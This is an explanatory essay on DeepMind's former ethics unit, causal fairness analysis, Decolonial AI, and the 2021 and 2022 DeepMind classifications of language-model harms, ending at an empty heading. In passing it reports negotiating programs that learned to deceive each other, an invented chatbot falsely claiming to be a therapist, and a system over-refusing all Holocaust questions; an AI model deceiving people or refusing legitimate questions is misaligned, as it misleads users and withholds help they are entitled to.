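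Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply to a college with two departments. Eighty of the men apply to engineering and 20 to English, while 20 of the women apply to engineering and 80 to English. English admits 20 per cent of both men and women. Engineering has more places and admits 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women.

The college then admits 52 men, 48 in engineering and 4 in English. It admits 26 women, 10 in engineering and 16 in English. If $r_m(d)$ and $r_w(d)$ are the admission rates of men and women in department $d$, the gap of 26 percentage points splits into two parts:

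$$\underbrace{\sum_d \big[p(d\mid m)-p(d\mid w)\big]\,r_m(d)}_{\text{through department: } 24}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_d p(d\mid w)\,\big[r_m(d)-r_w(d)\big]}_{\text{direct: } 2}$$

Engineering's discrimination deprives the women of 2 places, since 28 of them would have got in at the men's rate. The remaining 24 points come from the choice of department.

Discrimination explains either 2 or 8 of the 26 points, depending on the question. Its effect on women as a group is 2 points. If engineering had instead treated men as badly as it treats women, 44 men would have got in rather than 52, and the direct effect would be 8 points. This figure is larger because far more men apply to engineering.

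The 24 points are harder to judge. Chiappa and Isaac say that rejecting women more often because of the department they chose could count as fair with respect to the college's own responsibility. That seems right if the women chose freely. But if schools had steered girls away from engineering, the arrow from gender to department would reflect an injustice, even if the college had not added to it. If the college had cut places in English because women apply there, the fault would lie in the arrow from department to decision. The admission figures could be the same in all three cases.

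DeepMind (2019) wrote that a real case at the University of California, Berkeley, had inspired the example. In 1973 Berkeley's graduate school rejected women at a higher rate than men, mainly because women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. The researchers who first studied the figures thought that the admissions committees had been quite fair on the whole, and that women had been filtered out earlier in their education.

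The diagrams also show why hiding people's gender from a decision-maker often achieves so little. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which uses the same kind of network, calls this "fairness through unawareness". Hiding the protected trait removes the arrow from it to the decision, which prevents overt discrimination. In the invented college, this would raise the number of women admitted from 26 to 28 and leave the other 24 points of the gap untouched. To close the rest at admission, the college would have to take gender into account, and many people would object to that too.

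Chiappa and Isaac used their approach to re-examine the debate over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and her colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica had reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Much of the debate that followed was about which error rates should be equal across groups. One proposal was that the tool should wrongly flag the same share of people who do not reoffend in each group. Another, called predictive parity, was that the same share of flagged people in each group should go on to reoffend. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) credits Chiappa and Isaac with showing that such criteria were inappropriate for judging COMPAS.

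A program that learned to reproduce the college's past decisions perfectly would have no errors for either sex, so it would pass both tests. It would still turn away the women whom engineering had rejected for being women. The tests compare predictions with the record, so they can't detect an injustice that is already in the record. Arrest and conviction figures may well have the same fault, because they depend on whom the police choose to stop.

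The main weakness of this approach is that somebody has to draw the diagram. Chiappa and Isaac acknowledge that they did not discuss how to make reasonable assumptions about its structure or how to estimate the probabilities, and they warn that both are obstacles to using the method properly. Even a perfect diagram does not settle which paths are unfair.

 Two people could agree on every number in the college example and still disagree about the 24 points.

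The paper does not name the unit, even in its acknowledgements, which thank five people. The September 2019 page for DeepMind's *The Podcast* lists Harding as co-lead of the unit, but Chiappa and Isaac only as research scientists. They may still have worked with the unit, since a job title doesn't show which team someone is on, and the paper's subject exactly matches the unit's first theme.

### Decolonial AI

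Isaac also worked with Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind and Marie-Therese Png of the University of Oxford on a very different paper, *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020). They start from the idea of coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They argue that digital systems can become places of extraction and exploitation, much as physical territories did, because the people who build them inherit old institutions and values without questioning them (RealKM, *Decolonial AI*, 2021). They describe three kinds of harm.

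*Algorithmic oppression* is the unjust subordination of one group through automated systems, to the benefit of another. One example is a police force relying on face recognition that works badly on darker skin.

*Algorithmic exploitation* covers the ways companies and others use these tools to take advantage of marginalised people. Very Good Science's reading group notes, *Decolonial AI* (2024), give the example of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where people label data for low pay. A company may also choose to test a new system first on people whose laws protect them least.

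*Algorithmic dispossession* means that a few gain power, assets or rights while the majority lose them. For example, if a few rich countries write the rules for AI, everyone else has to follow rules they had no part in making.

The categories overlap, and a single system could involve all three. They are mainly useful for drawing attention to people whom a test of the finished product would miss. The college example compares applicants with one another, and its diagram leaves out the workers who prepare an admissions program's data. Even a program that is perfectly fair to applicants might depend on badly paid workers abroad for this.

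Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics in response. In a "critical technical practice", engineers would question the assumptions in their work as they do it. In "reverse tutelage", those with power would learn from those without it. This includes documenting a project's assumptions and doing research with the communities it affects. The third tactic is to renew "affective and political communities", so that people act out of solidarity and can shape AI for themselves instead of receiving help from benevolent outsiders.

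This fits poorly with the unit's founding statement, in which the company undertook to make AI work "for the benefit of all". The RSA had already objected that an ethical company still holds power over others, even if it uses that power kindly, and two of DeepMind's own researchers were now making a similar argument. DeepMind deserves credit for letting them publish it. But it would be hard to hold a company to their tactics, because the researchers set no test for when a laboratory has learned enough from the people it affects, or for how much control it should give up.

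In the paper by Mohamed and colleagues, the two company authors give their affiliation as "DeepMind, London", without naming the unit. The paper is more clearly connected to the two later classifications of harm from language models. Isaac co-authored both, and the phrase "sociotechnical foresight" in the paper's subtitle describes fairly well what they attempt. Other writers still use the three categories. Zhang and Lu (2026), for example, apply them to alignment research.

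### What became of the unit

DeepMind wanted the unit to have about 25 staff by October 2018. A later, undated company page, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, describes a team of "ethicists and policy researchers" without giving its size, so it doesn't show whether DeepMind met that target. The page does suggest a change of emphasis. DeepMind introduced the unit in 2017 to explore the effects of AI on the world, while the team on the later page was meant to guide the responsible development of AI and work closely with the company's researchers to find ways of reducing risk.

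By then the unit was losing its most senior supporter. Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that DeepMind had placed Mustafa Suleyman on leave in August 2019 after controversy over some of his projects. A spokeswoman said only that he was taking time out "after 10 hectic years". He had already lost day-to-day control of the health work, and Google had announced in late 2018 that it would absorb that work into a new division of its own. In December 2019 he announced he was leaving DeepMind for a job at Google.

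Suleyman ran DeepMind's "applied" division, and the unit's old web page was in the applied section of the company's site. The unit may therefore have belonged to his division, although a web address is weak evidence of that. He had been the unit's most prominent defender. At the launch he had told an interviewer that in a year he might well look back and see things that weren't right with it.

Harding was still co-lead in September 2019. She later left DeepMind, and was running a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge by 2024, when she published the book *AI Needs You*. Legassick stayed longer, and still listed DeepMind as his affiliation when the second classification came out in June 2022.

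The name seems to have gone out of use gradually. DeepMind's undated job advertisement *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society* used it for a team that wrote ethical guidelines for life sciences research and advised internal projects on their risks. *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of public-interest technology projects, now lists the unit as "put to rest". The directory added the entry in February 2022 and last changed it in July 2026, but neither date shows when the unit ended.

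Meanwhile, ethics had become part of how DeepMind managed its own projects. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company applied its operating principles when it released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins. Sasha Brown, a co-author, also worked on both classifications. In 2017, Quartz had seen no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. The AlphaFold release was an example of the company examining its own work, although the company also reported the result itself.

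Google DeepMind now divides the work among several bodies. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which assesses research and projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg, which deals with extreme risks from more powerful systems. The company also has teams for technical safety, ethics, governance, security and public engagement. William Hawkins, another co-author of the classifications, leads a team called Responsibility Product Management and previously led teams for safety governance and evaluations, according to his Oxford Internet Institute profile.

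Some of the public work has continued. In 2023 the company held nine roundtables with civil society groups, on subjects from disability to national security, and published a summary for policymakers in *AI Policy Discovery*. Google DeepMind (2024) presented *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* as an example of its "responsible research" in slides from September 2024, under the heading of foresight.

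## What risks did the 2021 report list, and how does each arise?

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which DeepMind published in December 2021, lists 21 risks in six areas. Weidinger and colleagues found possible harms in research on AI ethics and safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, as well as in civil society reports and the news, and added some from their own experience. They began the work in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021.

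The report reviews existing evidence and contains no new experiments. A typical entry describes a risk, gives published examples and adds a short, usually invented exchange between a user and a model. The report labels eleven risks "observed", meaning that they are well-documented problems that already need a remedy, and ten "anticipated", meaning that more work is needed to establish how likely they are and in what circumstances. The labels don't indicate how severe a risk is.

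Most of the evidence comes from models that are now old, especially GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Some comes from other language software, such as voice assistants.

### What the report built on

Weidinger and colleagues cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, on subjects as different as electricity use and the phrase "women doctors". Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in the paper whether language models can be too big. They presented it in March 2021 at FAccT, the conference that later published DeepMind's shorter classification.

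The paper was already notorious by then. Timnit Gebru had co-led an AI ethics team at Google, DeepMind's sister company. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to remove her name, though Google maintained that she had resigned. Another author signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), list Margaret Mitchell among her collaborators.

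Bender and colleagues started with the environmental effects of training. They cited an estimate that developing one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Such a search repeats training many times, so a single run emits much less. They put one run of BERT, a Google model from 2018, at about the energy of a flight across America.

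They then asked whose writing the models learn from. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, a discussion site. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8 and 15 per cent were women or girls. More text from the same sites would not correct this imbalance. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they have the resources to document.

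"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from the claim that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people habitually assume that someone intended what they read. In the paper's worst example of misplaced trust, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

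Little in DeepMind's classification depends on whether language models understand anything, which is still disputed. For example, a model that prints someone's home address does the same damage whether or not it understands what it printed.

The two groups differed more over what to do. Bender and colleagues questioned whether the field needed ever larger models. Weidinger and colleagues believed that every risk they listed could feasibly be mitigated, and they mostly discussed how to build the models more carefully. That conclusion was convenient for DeepMind, which was building large models itself, though it could still be right.

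The other large survey behind the report was *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, mostly at Stanford University. Developers train a "foundation model" once on broad data and then adapt it to many purposes, so a fault in it can spread to every product built on it. Weidinger and colleagues cite the survey for the idea that language models may be a "foundational" technology. It appeared in August 2021, when they were finishing the report or had just finished it, so it probably influenced the report's framing more than its design.

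### The six areas

The risks divide as follows, with the names slightly shortened.

| Area | Observed risks | Anticipated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |
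| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from poor information, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyber attacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes from implying that a system has a gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-like systems, or unsafe use of them; exploiting users' trust, nudging or manipulation |
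| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental harm from operating models; unequal access to the benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

### Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity

A model can do harm in this area by doing well at its training task, because the more closely it matches unjust text, the more accurately it reproduces the injustice in that text.

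The best-known evidence is a test of GPT-3 by Abubakar Abid and colleagues. The model's completions matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases, and "Jewish" with "money" in 5 per cent. A link as frequent as the first is unlikely to be chance, but the researchers designed the test to bring out such associations, so ordinary users would not have seen them at these rates.

Weidinger and colleagues say training text is unfair because it records an unequal society and because some people write much less of it than others. They also distinguish stereotypes that appear in a single output from those that appear only across many. One fantasy story with a male villain is unobjectionable, but if a model writes a hundred fantasy stories and none has a female villain, there is a pattern that nobody could find by checking the stories one at a time.

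*Toxic language* includes insults, threats and incitement. Samuel Gehman and colleagues showed that models could produce it even from innocuous prompts. Developers can't simply ban a list of words, because meaning depends on the speaker and the period. "Queer" was a slur for decades before many of the people it was used against adopted it.

*Lower performance* means that a model handles a group's language less well or contains less information about that group. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, yet nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training data for it. Performance can also differ between dialects or social classes within a language. The problem can be hard to detect because people adapt. Someone who learns that a voice assistant handles their dialect badly will speak to it in standard English, and the developer's records will then show a satisfied user. Discrimination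 law may not help, since in many countries it does not cover class or education.

The fourth risk, *exclusionary norms*, arises when a model treats the usual case as the only one. Asked what a family is, it might describe a married man and woman with children and leave out other kinds of family. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that part of the cause may be the rule of always choosing the most likely word, which also removed "she" from the sentences about surgeons.

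Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 training texts that define a family describe a married couple with children, and 40 describe something else. If the model always picks the most likely word, its output will describe the married couple every time. Mathematicians call this rule "argmax" because it returns the argument, here a word, at which a function reaches its maximum.

Many systems use nucleus sampling, a compromise between argmax and a plain random draw. It draws at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.9. The effect on a minority depends on its size:

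| Rule for choosing the output | Split of 60/40 in the data | Split of 95/5 in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| Random draw | 60/40 | 95/5 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 60/40 | 100/0 |

The compromise keeps large minorities in the output but still removes small ones. Argmax picks the most common option even when it lacks a majority. If 30 texts described a married couple and seven other kinds of family had 10 texts each, the program would print the married couple every time, although 70 of the 100 texts described something else.

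The idea comes from *Image Cropping on Twitter*, in which Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) examined software that cropped pictures around the single point most likely to draw a viewer's eye. Even when several faces in a group photograph scored almost equally, the software always picked the same one, so everyone on the site saw the same crop. Yee and colleagues named this effect "argmax bias" and left measuring it to later work. Both its size and its extension to language models were therefore still conjecture in 2021.

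Weidinger and colleagues also wrongly cite this study as finding that the software emphasised women's bodies over their heads. Twitter users had made that complaint, and Yee and colleagues tested it on 100 pictures of each sex. At most three crops per sex missed the head, usually because the crop was centred on something like the number on a sports shirt. The study did find other disparities, such as the software choosing white women over Black men 63.5 per cent of the time.

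Weidinger and colleagues think this kind of error could grow through a feedback loop, if later models are trained on the output of earlier ones. Suppose a quarter of the next model's training text comes from the model that always describes the married couple, and the rest from people who write as before. The minority's share falls from 40 per cent to $0.75\times 40=30$ per cent. If the same thing happens with each new model, and people start to write more like the text they read, the share falls to 22.5 per cent and then to about 17. If each model instead chose descriptions at random, in proportion to their share of its training text, the minority's share would stay at 40 per cent on average.

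Even without this loop, a model continues to reflect the norms of the period when its training text was written. The authors call this "value lock-in", following Bender and colleagues, who worried that models would preserve views that social movements were trying to change.

### Information hazards

The second area is information hazards, Nick Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom was one of the unit's six fellows.

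Leaks arise because a model can store parts of its training text word for word. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 0.1 per cent of the samples they drew from GPT-2 were verbatim copies of training text, some with personal details. In a worse case, Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company ScatterLab, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Users brought a class action, and the company was fined for collecting their data without consent.

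A model can also invade someone's privacy without having seen anything private about them. If people who follow certain accounts tend to share a religion, software can guess a stranger's religion from the accounts they follow. Removing the stranger's data from the training set would not prevent this, because the pattern comes from other people's data. Researchers had already used tweets to predict political views, age and relapses into addiction. Wrong guesses can also cause harm, since an employer or a police force may act on them. Weidinger and colleagues label this risk "anticipated" because the evidence came from software built to make such predictions.

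The last risk in the area covers other sensitive facts, such as military or trade secrets. It also includes correct answers that a humane person would not give. For example, a user who asks about methods of suicide needs the number of a helpline, not a description of the methods.

### Misinformation

The earlier false answer about Australia's capital came from false training text. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model would still make false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their example is a training set with two sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat".

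Consider the simplest kind of language model, which predicts each word from the word before it. Half of its sentences start with "Leila" and half with "Max". After "owns a", it has seen "car" once and "cat" once, so each gets a probability of one half. The chain rule then gives

$$p(\text{Leila owns a cat})=\tfrac12\times 1\times 1\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$$

which is exactly the probability of "Leila owns a car". Half of everything the model produces has no support in its wholly truthful training set.

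A modern model processes the whole sentence, so it could learn to associate "Leila" with "car". But if the next sentence begins "Ana owns a", the model can only use the patterns it has learned about people in general. These systems are useful because they can produce new sentences, but the word patterns do not show which of those sentences are true.

This argument applies more generally because the training loss depends only on the text. If people had written exactly the same words in two worlds, but Ana owned a car in one and a cat in the other, training would produce the same model in both. Any statement it produced about what Ana owns would be false in at least one of them. Likely sentences are still true far more often than random ones, because people mostly write about the world they live in. But this accuracy is a side effect of training, and it declines on topics where people write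 little or repeat mistakes.

Weidinger and colleagues add two further difficulties. First, a sentence and its negation can be nearly identical as strings of words, as with "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly". One study found that BERT and a similar model, ELMo, did not reliably tell such pairs apart. Second, whether some sentences are true depends on time and place. "Obama is president" was true for eight years, but a training set may include the sentence without its date.

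The 2021 report concludes that making models larger would not fully solve the problem of false statements. A test by Stephanie Lin and colleagues supported this conclusion, as larger models repeated common false beliefs more often. GPT-3 also tended to name common things in place of rare ones, giving "America" where the right answer was an obscure town in Namibia.

Developers have since stopped relying on next-word prediction alone. They now usually train a chatbot further on people's ratings of its answers, and often on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a program can check. On those problems, a correct answer earns a reward even if its wording was unlikely in the original text. Many systems also search the web before answering, which deals with most questions whose answers change, such as who is president. But raters can prefer a confident mistake, most questions have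 no automatic check, and web pages contain errors. The 2021 argument still describes what next-word prediction alone can achieve, but it is a much weaker guide to how a finished product behaves.

Better accuracy may not reduce the harm, because people check less when a system is usually right. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is correct 99 per cent of the time may be more hazardous than one that is correct half the time. This depends on how often people act on answers without checking them. If users do this with 1 in 100 answers from the less accurate model, they make 0.5 mistakes per 100 answers. If they do it with 90 in 100 from the more accurate model, they make 0.9. But if they act unchecked on even 2 in 100 answers from the less accurate model, they make 1 mistake per 100, which is more than with the accurate one.

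For material harm and for leading users to unethical acts, the label "observed" refers to bad outputs that researchers had seen, and nobody had yet shown that a user had acted on one. For the first, the main example is a medical chatbot built on GPT-3, which told a fictitious patient, played by testers, that he should kill himself. For the second, the evidence is that GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of what people did.

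### Malicious uses

In the fourth area, a person sets out to cause harm and the model makes it easier. All four risks in this area are anticipated.

Scams are one example of how this could work. Sending a million emails already costs almost nothing. Most of the work is in writing back to everyone who replies to find out who will hand over money. Suppose that 100 people reply and 5 of them would pay. If a model can handle the first few exchanges, the criminal needs to spend time on only those 5. A model trained on someone's messages could also imitate that person when writing to their relatives.

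It was less clear that language models would make disinformation cheaper to produce. Weidinger and colleagues report a workshop at which some participants expected hired writers to remain cheaper. They also cite a student who used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, with few readers noticing that a model had written it. This shows that the text could pass as human, but it is little evidence that a campaign could change anyone's mind. Weidinger and colleagues thought the biggest danger might be a false impression of majority opinion, as when automated comments flooded an American government consultation on internet regulation in 2017, which took only simple software.

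The risk of malicious code was also mostly a forecast. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that a programming assistant based on GPT-3 might make it cheaper to write malware that changes its form to avoid detection. At the time, a person still had to correct such code.

The last risk, surveillance, is unusual because the model does harm by working well. A language model can learn from a few examples to pick out a kind of text. Social networks used such systems to find hate speech, and one company reported that they detected up to 95 per cent of the hate speech it removed. A government could use the same method to find criticism of itself. Improving the model's accuracy would make this harm worse, so Weidinger and colleagues say that some applications should be questioned as a whole.

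### Human-computer interaction

Conversation adds its own risks because people respond to fluent language as they would to a person, even when they know they are talking to software. In a 2012 experiment by Youjeong Kim and Shyam Sundar, people found information from a chatbot more credible when the chatbot seemed more human.

In the report's invented example, a user who feels anxious asks a chatbot for help, and it replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. The user may then rely on it for treatment it can't provide. People may also start to hold the chatbot responsible for bad advice, which takes attention away from the company that built it.

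Trust can also lead people to disclose private information. In one experiment, people disclosed more to a human-like system than to a machine-like one. Other users may confide in a chatbot because it is not a person and won't judge them. A company could design its product to encourage either reaction, then keep or sell what it learned. Weidinger and colleagues also mention two programs that learned to negotiate with each other in English. The programs came to deceive each other because deception helped them get better deals, although nobody had designed them to do so.

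The only observed risk here concerns stereotypes. A study of five South Korean voice assistants found that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. The authors admit that most such products did not yet run on language models. The stereotypes came from designers' choices, which the designers could change without altering the model.

### Automation, access and the environment

The sixth area covers effects on whole societies. Weidinger and colleagues say these effects arise from widespread use that benefits some groups far more than others. They also say the effects depend heavily on economic conditions and are hard to forecast.

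The environmental entry covers the energy and water that companies use to run a model after training it. The chipmaker Nvidia estimated that running models accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of all machine learning work, and Amazon gave a similar figure for its cloud service. More efficient models may not reduce total energy use. If a developer halves the energy per answer but people then ask for three times as many answers, total use rises by half.

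The 2021 report considers mass unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. It treats inequality as the greater concern, with a few well-paid jobs building the systems and many poorly paid ones checking their output. It cites official American forecasts of fewer customer service jobs by 2029 but rapidly growing demand for translators. Translators' work is at least as exposed to language models as customer service work, so the forecasts show how little anyone could predict about jobs from the technology alone.

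Language models can displace creative work without breaking the law, because copyright protects a particular text more than its style. For example, a model can write poems that don't copy a living poet's but are similar enough to replace them in the market. The report notes that cheap substitutes could also benefit readers, so it does not treat every such loss to writers as a loss to society.

Weidinger and colleagues label unequal access as observed, and the only evidence in their appendix is the paper by Bender and colleagues, which is more an argument than a measurement. Bender and colleagues point out that a voice assistant is most useful to someone who can afford the device and speaks a kind of English it handles well.

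### Where the risks originate

After the six areas, Weidinger and colleagues look at the same risks from the developer's side and ask at what stage each one enters. They name six points of origin:

- *The choice of training data* accounts for most of the discrimination and toxicity, and for the presence of private details.
- *The robustness of the model* affects whether private details in the training data come out again.
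- *The model's formal structure and training process* explain the misinformation, because training rewards likely text.
- *The computational cost* of training and running a model determines its environmental burden, together with how many people use it.
- *Intentional use* is the origin of the malicious uses, although a developer influences which uses are easy.
- *The accessibility of applications* decides who benefits, through the languages a model handles well and the price of using it.

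Knowing where a risk begins gives a developer an obvious place to start, but it may be easier to intervene later. Toxic output begins with the training data, for example, but checking the output may be easier than cleaning billions of sentences. None of the six points covers the harms of human-like conversation. The report's abstract attributes those partly to product design, which would have been a sensible seventh point.

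### Keeping private data from leaking

Several fixes can apply to one risk, such as the leak of a phone number. The number enters through the training data, so the first remedy is to redact it there. A program can find most phone numbers and bank details by their format and delete them before training. It will miss a sentence that identifies a woman by her job and street and mentions her illness, because nothing in the format marks it as private. People also withdraw consent after a model has been trained, and the developer cannot simply delete their sentences from it.

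The second remedy is to train the model in a way that limits how much it can retain about any one record. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this idea exact. (Dwork later gave the lecture on fairness in the series that DeepMind supported.) Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

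$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Adding or removing one person's record can hardly change the probability of any result. The number $\varepsilon$ sets how much the probability can change, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose a model trained without Alice's record would print her phone number by chance once in a million attempts. Ignoring $\delta$, a model trained with her record would print it at most 2.7 times in a million if $\varepsilon=1$, and at most about 3,000 times in a million if $\varepsilon=8$. The second limit is still only 0.3 per cent, but it is a far weaker guarantee, so a company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its $\varepsilon$ has told its users very little about how well their data is protected.

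Martín Abadi and colleagues showed in 2016 how to train a neural network this way. In ordinary training, each example in a batch calls for some change $g_i$ to the model's parameters, and the program applies the average. In the private version, the program first shrinks any change larger than a limit $C$, then adds random noise:

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

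Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The limit stops one unusual record from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share, because their changes add up while the noise stays the same size.

Weidinger and colleagues warn that both redaction and differential privacy may be impractical for text from the web. One reason is that the guarantee of differential privacy covers a single record, and a web page is a natural choice of record. If Alice's number appears on 50 pages, the limit on how much likelier the model can become to output it rises from a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{50\varepsilon}$. With a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per page, her number could become up to about 148 times likelier, compared with about 11 per cent likelier if it appeared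 on one page.

Differential privacy also does not prevent correct guesses. A model that has learned how religion correlates with the accounts people follow will make the same guess about Alice's religion whether or not she was in the data. Differential privacy guarantees only that including her record makes almost no difference. To prevent such guesses, a developer has to restrict what the application may infer.

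The third remedy is to limit access. A company can keep the model on its own computers, check its output, and block users who seem to be searching for personal data. ScatterLab instead uploaded a trained version of its chatbot, containing personal information, to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. But restricting access also limits outside testing. Weidinger and colleagues observe that few people outside the laboratories could test raw language models for risks, and conclude that much of the responsibility therefore falls on the developers.

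### Why the fixes have to go together

Each of these remedies can make another risk worse. The noise added in private training obscures patterns that appear in only a few examples, likely including those of dialects and languages that models already handle badly. To measure whether a model treats minorities fairly, a developer may need to collect more personal data about them, which reduces their privacy.

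Filters meant to reduce toxic output can also disadvantage marginalised groups. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large set of web text, excludes every page that contains any of about 400 words, most of them to do with sex. According to Bender and colleagues, this must also have weakened the influence of sites that gay and transgender people run for themselves. Such a filter can remove pages that use a reclaimed slur proudly, which could have taught a model the slur's newer meaning. Restrictions on a model's answers can also be too broad, as when a system refuses every question about the Holocaust to avoid hate speech and so cannot help a pupil who wants to learn what happened.

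Updating a model also involves trade-offs between risks. Weidinger and colleagues recommend updating models with recent text so that they keep up with new facts and changing norms. Elsewhere, they note that recent information makes a model more useful for disinformation, which draws on current events. Frequent retraining also uses more energy, so choosing a schedule requires weighing these risks together.

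Careful selection of training text can reduce stereotypes, toxic language and leaks at once, because all three originate in that text. A product designer can stop a voice assistant from presenting itself as a submissive woman, but no developer can protect public debate from misinformation without help from governments and civil society. Weidinger and colleagues list seven kinds of response, from regulation to the design of user interfaces, but do not rank them or match them to particular risks. The list therefore gives little help to a reader who has to choose among them on a limited budget.

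The report also leaves open what score a model needs on a fairness test before a company may release it. People disagree about what counts as toxic, so the report calls for a wide range of people to help set such thresholds. It acknowledges that language models may be unable to meet the standard for some high-stakes uses.

### What the report leaves out

Weidinger and colleagues leave out benefits, although a medical chatbot that gives some bad advice might still help patients who would otherwise have no advice at all. They do see "tremendous potential" in language models for research and applications.

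They also excluded risks specific to one application, risks from capabilities they expected to be years away, and risks from multimodal systems, which combine language with images or robotics. Most leading chatbots now accept images, so the last exclusion matters more than it did in 2021. A stereotype can appear in a picture with a neutral caption, and a test of the text alone would miss it.

The most debatable exclusion is harm from training. The report covers the operation of models and only briefly mentions the energy used in training, the supply chains behind the hardware, and the working conditions of data labelers. William Isaac, a co-author, had written about those workers a year earlier in *Decolonial AI*. Unlike most of the listed risks, harm from training occurs before anyone uses the model.

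## What did the 2022 version change, and where is the taxonomy weak?

Weidinger and colleagues presented the shorter version of their classification at the FAccT conference in Seoul in June 2022. The 16-page paper keeps the six areas, but replaces "toxicity" with "hate speech" in the name of the first and renames the last "environmental and socioeconomic harms". It omits the invented conversations, the section on points of origin and one of the risks. Although the list was shorter, they now called it "comprehensive", having called it an "initial taxonomy" in 2021.

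The abstract and introduction of the 2022 version give the number of risks as 21, but the body has headings for only 20, ten observed and ten anticipated. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) also lists 20 when it reprints the classification. The 2022 version merged two of the earlier report's 21 risks into others and split one in two, which leaves 20. The figure of 21 is probably left over from the earlier report.

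| 2021 report | 2022 paper | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination (observed) | The same (observed) | None |
| Exclusionary norms (observed) | The same (observed) | None |
| Toxic language (observed) | Hate speech and offensive language (observed) | Renamed |
| Lower performance for some languages and groups (observed) | The same (observed) | None |
| Leaking private information (observed) | Leaking sensitive information (observed) | Broadened |
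| Correctly inferring private information (anticipated) | Correctly inferring sensitive information (anticipated) | Broadened |
| Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information (anticipated) | No separate entry | Merged into the two risks above |
| False or misleading information (observed) | The same (observed) | None |
| Material harm from poor information (observed) | The same (observed) | Broadened |
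| Leading users to unethical or illegal acts (observed) | No separate entry | Merged into material harm |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation (anticipated) | The same (observed) | Relabelled |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (anticipated) | The same (anticipated) | None |
| Code for cyber attacks, weapons or malicious use (anticipated) | Code for cyber security threats (anticipated) | Narrower heading |
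| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship (anticipated) | The same (anticipated) | None |
| Overreliance on human-like systems, or unsafe use (anticipated) | The same (anticipated) | None |
| Exploiting trust, nudging or manipulation (anticipated) | Exploiting trust to obtain private information (anticipated); nudging, deception or manipulation (anticipated) | Split in two |
| Stereotypes from an implied gender or ethnicity (observed) | The same (observed) | None |
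| Environmental harm from operating models (observed) | The same (observed) | None |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs (anticipated) | The same (anticipated) | None |
| Undermining creative economies (anticipated) | The same (anticipated) | None |
| Unequal access to the benefits (observed) | The same (anticipated) | Relabelled |

### Mergers and splits

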